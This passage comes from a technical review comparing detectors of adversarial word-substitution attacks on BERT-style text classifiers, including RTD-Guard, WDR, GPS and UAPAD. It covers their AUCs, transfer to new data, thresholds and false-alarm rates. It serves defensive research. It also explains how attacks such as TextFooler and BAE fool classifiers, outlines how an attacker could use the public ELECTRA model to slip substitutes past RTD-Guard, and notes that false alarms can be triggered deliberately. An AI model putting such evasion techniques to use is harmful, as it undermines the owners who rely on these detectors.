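Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, with BERT as the victim. They compared it with six other detectors on three datasets and four attacks. RTD-Guard had the best AUC in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was TF-adj on IMDb, where RDE led by 98.0% to 96.5%. These are the AUCs for TextFooler (TF) and BAE:

| Detector | AG News, TF | AG News, BAE | IMDb, TF | IMDb, BAE | Yelp, TF | Yelp, BAE |
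|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6% | 66.3% | 75.1% | 65.0% | 76.8% | 66.5% |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 71.6% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 87.6% | 70.3% |
| RDE | 97.1% | 95.3% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| WDR | 97.2% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| GradMask | 96.4% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.3% |

The comparison with FGWS is the most informative because the two detectors have the same structure. Each picks out suspicious words, alters them and measures how much the victim model's confidence changes. FGWS picks the words using word counts from the victim's training set, while RTD-Guard uses a model pretrained on general English. Even without those counts, RTD-Guard leads by at least 7 points in every combination.

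General knowledge may not explain all of that lead. FGWS inserts common synonyms, which may fail to undo BAE's substitutions, whereas masking removes a substitute whatever it means. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version of FGWS that masks the five rarest words. That test would show how much of the lead comes from choosing better words to mask.

The lead over the other detectors is much smaller. In the 11 combinations where RTD-Guard scored highest, it beat the next-best detector by 0.6 to 2.4 points, and repeated runs of the same detector can differ by as much. On AG News and IMDb, Yoo and colleagues reported higher AUCs for RDE than this comparison did in six of eight combinations, by up to 2.1 points. For perplexity on AG News with BAE, they reported 73.0%, compared with 66.3% here. With their figures for RDE, RTD-Guard would keep most of its lead but only tie on AG News with TF-adj.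 Its more important advantage over RDE, WDR and GradMask is that it needs less access to the victim model or fewer queries.

The comparison leaves out SST-2, the benchmark dataset on which detectors did worst. Its median sentence is 16 words long, so masking five tokens would hide almost a third of a typical sentence, compared with 11% of an AG News item and 3% of an IMDb review. Masking that much of a short review could cause false alarms, a problem WDR also has with short texts.

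### Masking, model size and speed

Zhu and colleagues varied the way RTD-Guard hides the suspicious tokens and the size of the discriminator. The AUCs on AG News were:

| Version | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Large, mask | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| ELECTRA-Large, unknown-word marker | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| ELECTRA-Large, deletion | 97.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
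| ELECTRA-Large, refilling the gaps | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| ELECTRA-Base, mask | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| ELECTRA-Small, mask | 97.7% | 97.5% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

The method of hiding tokens matters little. Deleting them lowers performance by about one point and works with any classifier. This is useful for an owner who rents a classifier online, because that classifier may not support BERT's mask marker.

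Model size also matters less than one might expect. ELECTRA-Small has 14 million parameters, about a twenty-fourth of ELECTRA-Large's, but beats FGWS and perplexity in every combination. On IMDb and Yelp, ELECTRA-Base equalled or beat ELECTRA-Large in five of eight combinations, so the results don't quite support Zhu and colleagues' claim that larger models do progressively better on all datasets and attacks.

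They also varied the number of masked tokens in both RTD-Guard and GradMask, which selects words by the victim model's gradients. As the number rose, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's F1 stayed stable or improved. They attribute this to the words each method selects. Gradients pick out words that support the current label, which in a clean review are the words that express the opinion, so masking several of them removes the evidence for the label. ELECTRA picks out words that look out of place, which in clean text tend to be names, rare terms and connecting words.

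This is plausible, but Zhu and colleagues do not report what share of the masked tokens an attack had altered, and they do not try masking five tokens at random. Tuck and Verma's detector lost only 10 to 12 points of accuracy when it masked random words, so a random baseline might do better than expected.

RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 AG News texts, or 14 milliseconds per text. The two queries to the victim model took 17.8 seconds of this, and ELECTRA-Large took the rest. Screening every text with RTD-Guard takes about four times as long as running the victim model alone, which took 8.9 seconds. FGWS took 78.3 seconds and GradMask took 168.3 seconds.

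### What RTD-Guard still has to be given

Zhu and colleagues describe RTD-Guard as needing no training or attacked data, which is largely fair compared with earlier detectors. RTD-Guard uses no word counts, internal features or gradients, and ELECTRA is not trained on the task or on any attack.

The threshold of 0.09 is an exception, because Zhu and colleagues determined it on a validation set. They don't say whether that set included attacked texts, how they settled on five masked tokens, or how many clean texts RTD-Guard flags at this threshold. The published AUCs and true positive rates do not depend on the threshold. Anyone using RTD-Guard with their own classifier would need at least some clean texts to measure how many it wrongly flags at 0.09.

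RTD-Guard also relies on the victim for its final score so, like WDR, it needs access to the victim but not to the texts the victim was trained on. It may need a new threshold for a different victim, because GradMask, which also measures a fall in confidence, did much worse with a less confident victim. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only with BERT as the victim.

RTD-Guard is also untested against an attacker who knows how it works. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it on every candidate word and choose substitutes that it scores as less suspicious than five harmless tokens. RTD-Guard would then mask the harmless tokens and leave the substitutes in place.

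### Names and specialist vocabulary

Discriminators give names high replacement scores because names are hard to predict, as with the surname in the invented film review. Remnants of computer code can also score highly. In one AG News example from Zhu and colleagues, the characters "#39;" appear where an apostrophe should be, and RTD-Guard used two of its five masks on them. A rare word can also use up several masks, because ELECTRA splits it into fragments.

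Wrongly flagging a word does no harm if the label doesn't depend on it. Masking an actor's name in a film review rarely obscures whether the review is favourable. In topic classification, a name may be the best evidence for the label, but news items usually contain other clues, and RTD-Guard did well on AG News.

Specialist text could be harder for RTD-Guard. A classifier that sorts clinical notes by department might recognise cancer cases mainly by drug names. Those names are rare in general English, so ELECTRA might rank them as the most suspicious words. If masking them lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.50, S would be 0.20, and RTD-Guard would flag an ordinary note. The words ranked most suspicious would also be the ones that decide the label, which is the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found in gradients.

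Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on news and online reviews in everyday English. ELECTRA-Large was pretrained on newswire and web pages, which probably included a good deal of similar text. They acknowledge that RTD-Guard needs a discriminator for the language of the text, and the higher rate of false flags on tweets suggests that unfamiliar styles of English can also cause errors. Anyone using RTD-Guard can check for this without attacked text by running it on a few hundred clean documents and counting the false flags.

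## Detection when the original training data are missing or different

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on everyday English and with one victim model. Other researchers have tested transfer directly by using a detector on text, attacks or victim models other than those it was built with.

### A different source of clean text

Zhou and colleagues point out that a defender may not have the classifier's original training corpus. To see how much DISP depends on it, they trained both of its models on the full-length reviews in IMDb and used them to protect a classifier for the single sentences in SST-2. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on altered SST-2 sentences. The last column gives the share of DISP's improvement that remained after the change of training set:

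| Edit | No defence | DISP trained on SST-2 | DISP trained on IMDb | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted character | 65.0% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 98% |
| Deleted character | 65.4% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 95% |
| Swapped characters | 67.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 98% |
| Random word | 53.9% | 77.7% | 76.2% | 94% |
| Neighbouring word | 65.6% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 92% |
| All five | 63.5% | 80.8% | 80.1% | 95% |

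DISP's performance dropped very little, though slightly more on word substitutions than on misspellings. The difference is plausible because a model can recognize a misspelling in any text, but can detect a substitution only if it has learned which words to expect.

However, both datasets consist of film reviews. The test therefore covers the case where a classifier's owner has lost the training texts but can collect similar ones. It does not show whether a DISP trained on film reviews could protect a news classifier. Zhou and colleagues also tested transfer in only one direction, probably the easier one. IMDb's training set contains about five times as many words as SST-2's, based on the average lengths they report, and the extra text may have made up for the difference in style.

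The results also measure the victim's accuracy after repair, which is a poor measure of the discriminator's own performance. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many altered SST-2 words the IMDb version found, or how it affected clean sentences. It may have flagged too few words. If each training text contained one altered word, the discriminator learned a rate of about one altered word in 262, whereas the rate in the SST-2 test would be about one in 19.

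### From film reviews to news

Mosca and colleagues changed the subject of the texts as well. Their detector, WDR, should transfer more easily because it judges the victim's reactions instead of words. They trained one copy on IMDb and another on AG News, in both cases with PWWS attacks on DistilBERT. They then tested both copies on other datasets and attacks without retraining them. These are some of the F1 scores:

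| Test texts | Trained on IMDb | Trained on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| IMDb, BAE | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| AG News, BAE | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 75.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 71.0% |

For PWWS, training on the other dataset lowered detection performance by 0.7 points on IMDb and 0.5 points on AG News, which is within the margin of error. This is better evidence of transfer than DISP's test, because the topic, the number of labels and the victim classifier all changed together, and the detector transferred in both directions.

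WDR scored lower on BAE because it raised more false alarms, not because it missed more attacks. The copy trained on IMDb caught 96.3% of BAE's attacks on IMDb reviews and 94.2% of PWWS's. Recall and F1 together imply that this copy flagged about 20% of the clean reviews in the BAE test and 10% in the PWWS test. On AG News, the corresponding figures are 33% and 10%.

The attack probably affects false alarms on clean text because Mosca and colleagues paired each attacked text with its original. BAE seldom fools the victim model on AG News, and it presumably succeeds most often when a label already depends on one or two words. Removing one of those words from the original changes the label too, so the original resembles an attacked text when WDR tests it. In everyday use, most labels depend less on one or two words, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

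WDR seems to struggle with short reviews even when it has trained on them, so its poor results on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews, may not be due to a failure of transfer alone. The scores imply that the copy trained on IMDb flagged about 36% of the clean reviews. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, trained WDR on Rotten Tomatoes itself and still obtained accuracies of only 55.5% to 77.1%, depending on the victim model.

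Changing only the victim had mixed effects. The WDR discriminator trained on IMDb with DistilBERT as the victim had an F1 of 92.4% when it protected BERT, but only about 84% when it protected a recurrent or convolutional network. On AG News, the same changes lowered F1 by at most 2.5 points. An owner who replaces a classifier can't assume that the old discriminator will work equally well with the new classifier.

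### New datasets, attacks and victims for GPS

Tuck and Verma ran similar tests on GPS, which measures how far the victim's internal vectors move when it masks important words. They compare each detector's F1 on its own kind of data with its F1 on new data. That comparison can mislead, because some test sets are harder than others. The last column of this table therefore gives the F1 of a GPS detector trained on the new kind of data:

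| Trained on | Tested on | F1, own data | F1, new data | F1, detector trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDb | 88.3% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| IMDb | Yelp | 90.2% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 84.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 84.4% | 86.2% | 94.3% |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 94.3% | 64.9% | 84.4% |
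| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 88.6% | 82.7% | 85.2% |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 88.0% | 88.6% |

A detector trained on Yelp scored 0.5 F1 points lower on IMDb than on Yelp, and one trained on IMDb scored 4.7 points lower on Yelp than on IMDb. Compared with detectors trained on the target dataset, though, the losses are 2.4 and 2.8 points, so neither direction is clearly easier. Both datasets contain long reviews with two possible labels, so this is a milder test than WDR's move from reviews to news.

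The same comparison casts doubt on Tuck and Verma's suggestion that DeBERTa's richer representations explain why detectors trained on it improved when applied to RoBERTa. A detector trained on RoBERTa does slightly better still, so attacks on RoBERTa may just be easier to detect.

GPS clearly failed to transfer from DeepWordBug, which misspells words, to BERT-Attack, which inserts common words that fit the context. Its F1 was 64.9%. Flagging every text in a balanced test set would give 66.7%, if Tuck and Verma calculated F1 for attacked texts in the usual way.

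They suggest that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks and that a detector trained on a weak attack will struggle with a stronger one. Another of their results suggests that GPS detects misspellings through a different signal. GPS was more accurate on the two word substitution attacks when it ranked the altered words more highly, with rank correlations of 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but there was no such relationship for DeepWordBug's misspellings. Neither explanation accounts for all the results, because the detector trained on DeepWordBug still had an F1 of 87.5% on TextFooler.

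The training attack therefore matters more than the dataset in these tests. An owner who expects word substitutions should not train only on misspellings, even though misspellings are easy to produce. The general anomaly detector of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by training on several attacks.

### UAPAD and universal perturbations

WDR and GPS can work without the victim's training texts, but they still need other texts and attacks on those texts. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) try to remove this requirement too in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*. Their detector, UAPAD, uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single list of numbers that changes the victim's label for most texts when added to their word embeddings.

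Such a perturbation depends mainly on the victim, so UAPAD can calculate it from unrelated text:

1. It takes random texts from the sentence-pair dataset MNLI and converts them to embeddings.
2. It adjusts these embeddings until the victim assigns them a label with more than 85% confidence. They no longer need to correspond to real words.
3. It starts with a random perturbation δ and changes it step by step to increase the victim's total loss on these inputs. After each step it rescales δ to a fixed length.
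4. It stops when δ pushes most of the predictions to the same label.

To check a new text with embeddings x, UAPAD runs the victim twice and flags the text if

f(x) ≠ f(x + w·δ)

Here f gives the victim model's label and w sets the strength of the perturbation. Like several other detectors, UAPAD relies on attacked texts lying closer than clean ones to the boundary between two labels, so that a small perturbation changes their label.

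If δ pushes most texts towards the label "negative", it should not change the label of an attacked text that the victim model already labels negative. With two labels, about half of all attacked texts could be like this, yet UAPAD's published accuracy is well above what it could reach if it missed them all. Gao and colleagues don't explain how it detects them.

They tested UAPAD on BERT classifiers with three attacks and three datasets. These are the accuracies for two of the attacks. The last column also counts attacks that failed to change the label:

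| Dataset and attack | DISP | FGWS | RDE | UAPAD | UAPAD, with failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 71.2% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 83.7% | 80.7% |
| SST-2, BERT-Attack | 70.8% | 70.3% | 83.4% | 87.4% | 84.9% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 68.8% | 74.7% | 83.2% | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| IMDb, BERT-Attack | 67.3% | 74.4% | 83.5% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 86.7% | 68.3% | 85.0% | 95.8% | 88.6% |
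| AG News, BERT-Attack | 83.5% | 68.2% | 88.2% | 94.9% | 92.0% |

UAPAD had the best accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons, including one tie, across tests with and without failed attacks. It did best on AG News, and Gao and colleagues suggest this is because a task with more labels allows a better estimate of the perturbation.

Gao and colleagues' results on IMDb are less trustworthy. They report 84.1% accuracy and an F1 of 72.6% for UAPAD against TextFooler, but on a balanced test set like the one they describe, that accuracy implies an F1 of at least 81.1%. When they include failed attacks, five of their six figures for RDE on IMDb are identical to those for RDE on SST-2, which looks like a copying error. They also report 83.2% accuracy for RDE against TextFooler on IMDb, whereas Yoo and colleagues' results correspond to about 93% on a balanced set. RDE may therefore still be the better choice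 for long reviews.

Rusert independently tested UAPAD against PWWS with three other victim models. The results on AG News support those of the original work, with accuracies of 90.8% to 94.1% compared with 94.4%. On IMDb, accuracies were between 70.0% and 77.0%, compared with 81.2%.

### What UAPAD still needs

Gao and colleagues say that they set w to 0.5 in every experiment and chose not to search for a better value. In their appendix, however, they say that they selected hyperparameters using validation texts and attacked versions of those texts. At least one of these statements must be incomplete.

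The best value of w also varies between victims. Rusert chose the value that gave the highest accuracy for each combination of victim and dataset, and these values ranged from 0.2 to 1.9. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, needed 0.2 or 0.3, while RoBERTa needed between 1.2 and 1.9. Choosing w this way requires attacked texts. An owner who has none could run UAPAD on clean texts from the task and raise w until it flags an acceptable share of them, but this still requires some data.

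UAPAD also needs white-box access, because it uses the victim model's gradients to calculate δ and adds δ to the embeddings of each new text. The method would suit a company that has a model but may not keep the customer texts used to train it.

UAPAD is fast, however. Checking 1,500 SST-2 sentences took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 for classifying them normally and 76.8 for RDE. UAPAD runs the victim model twice, which doubles the computation, but the two runs happen in parallel and add little time.

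### Requirements compared

The next table covers the six kinds of information that a detector may need. "Internals" means the victim's features, embeddings or gradients. A default threshold is one that the detector's designers fixed in advance, usually at a probability of 50%:

| Detector | Word counts from the training set | Clean text to learn from | Attacked text | Victim's internals | Model pretrained on general text | Clean text for a threshold |
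|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | no | yes | simple edits | no | BERT | default |
| ADFAR | no | yes, with labels | yes | retrains the victim | BERT | default |
| General anomaly detector | no | yes | yes | no | BERT | default |
| FGWS | yes | no | to choose a setting | no | word embeddings | yes |
| WDR | no | yes | yes | no | no | default |
| MLMD | no | no | for the threshold | no | RoBERTa | optional |
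| GPS | no | yes | yes | yes | no | default |
| TextShield | no | yes | yes | yes | no | default |
| RDE | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Perplexity | no | no | no | no | GPT-2 | yes |
| RTD-Guard | no | no | not for training | no | ELECTRA | yes |
| UAPAD | no | no | to choose w | yes | no | could replace attacked text |

FGWS is the only detector here defined by statistics from the victim model's own training set. Most of the others could use new clean text instead of the training texts, and DISP's transfer test suggests that this works when the new text is of the same kind.

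Losing access to the victim model would be a bigger problem than losing the original training data. Eight of the 12 detectors run the victim model on every text they check, and ADFAR is part of the victim model. Only DISP's discriminator, the general anomaly detector and perplexity can check a text without it.

### Alarm thresholds on unfamiliar text

A detector may need a different threshold for a new kind of text, even if its score still distinguishes adversarial text from clean text. For example, if the scores of clean film reviews follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above their mean, the detector flags 10% of clean reviews. If users start to write about something else and the average score of clean text rises by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rises to 22%. With a rise of a full standard deviation, it is 39%.

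The AUC may not reveal this problem at all. If the scores of clean and attacked texts rise by the same amount, an attacked text is just as likely as before to score higher than a clean one, so the AUC stays the same while the false positive rate at a fixed threshold nearly quadruples. A high AUC on several datasets therefore doesn't show that one threshold will work on all of them.

The sharpness detector that Tuck and Verma compared with GPS probably shows this effect. Its F1 was 91.3% on Yelp but fell to 75.5% when they applied it to IMDb, where a threshold chosen for IMDb gave 88.6%. Moving it from IMDb to Yelp lowered its F1 from 88.6% to 76.5%. Moving it from one attack to another did not lower its performance compared with choosing a threshold for the new attack. Tuck and Verma attribute the drops to the fixed threshold, which fits these results because a new dataset changes the clean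 texts and a new attack does not.

Rusert also measured how often three detectors wrongly flagged unaltered texts. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the victims he tested. It leaves out one SST-2 classifier whose own accuracy was only 55.7%:

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 10.7–14.5% | 11.9–20.0% | 9.6–14.7% |
| IMDb | 9.4–19.6% | 7.9–13.5% | 12.6–30.5% |
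| Rotten Tomatoes | 23.3–45.2% | 9.2–23.6% | 16.8–31.3% |
| SST-2 | 25.7–42.7% | 8.9–16.3% | 15.8–43.0% |

FGWS used the same two thresholds throughout, but its false positive rate varied from 7.9% to 23.6%. On Rotten Tomatoes alone, it ranged from 9.2% for RoBERTa to 23.6% for ALBERT. A threshold can therefore fail with a new victim model even if the texts stay the same. WDR raised many false alarms on the two collections of short reviews, even though Rusert had trained it separately on each dataset.

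A detector's owner can correct its threshold using clean text from the new source, without labels or attacked examples. To allow 10% false alarms, the owner scores a sample of clean texts and sets the threshold at the score that only a tenth of them exceed. With 500 texts, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 7% and 13%. Stricter limits need larger samples. For a 1% limit, only five of the 500 texts determine the threshold, so the true rate could easily be twice as high as intended.

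The sample also has to be free of attacked texts. If one incoming text in 100 is attacked and the owner sets the threshold at the top 1% of scores, attacked texts may fill much of that 1% and push the threshold too high to catch many of them. With the threshold at the top 10%, the same contamination makes little difference.

A new threshold restores the intended false positive rate but does not make clean and attacked texts easier to separate. WDR's scores for clean and attacked short reviews overlap heavily, so a threshold that reduced false alarms would also cause it to miss more attacks.

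### When few texts are attacked

Even a correct threshold can produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of incoming texts is attacked, and the detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Zhu and colleagues report that RTD-Guard detected 97.5% of TextFooler attacks on AG News items at a false positive rate of 10%. If 100 of every 10,000 texts were attacked, RTD-Guard would flag about 98 of those 100 and 990 of the 9,900 clean texts, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

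A better detection rate would hardly help. Catching every attack would raise precision from 9.0% to 9.2%. GPT-2's perplexity caught only 69.5% of the same attacks, and its precision would be 6.6%. The false positive rate has a much larger effect. This table shows the precision if the detection rate stayed at 97.5%:

| False positive rate | 1 text in 10 attacked | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
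| 10% | 52% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 49% |

A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. But even a detector that caught only 31.7% of attacks, the lowest rate for FGWS under stricter limits, would have a precision of 24% at a false positive rate of 1%. That is more than twice RTD-Guard's precision at a false positive rate of 10%.

Zhu and colleagues do not report RTD-Guard's detection rate at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUC of 98.4% is not enough to determine that rate, because two detectors with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at the low false positive rates that most owners would need.

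Attackers may also exploit false alarms, which Rusert found they could trigger deliberately. If people check every flagged text, these false alarms add to their work and may lead them to ignore the detector.

How much precision matters depends on what happens to a flagged text. If the owner rejects it, every false alarm blocks a legitimate user. If a person reviews it, the 990 false alarms in the example lead to 990 unnecessary checks. If the system only rewords or repairs it, many more false alarms are acceptable, since each does harm only if the repair changes a correct label.
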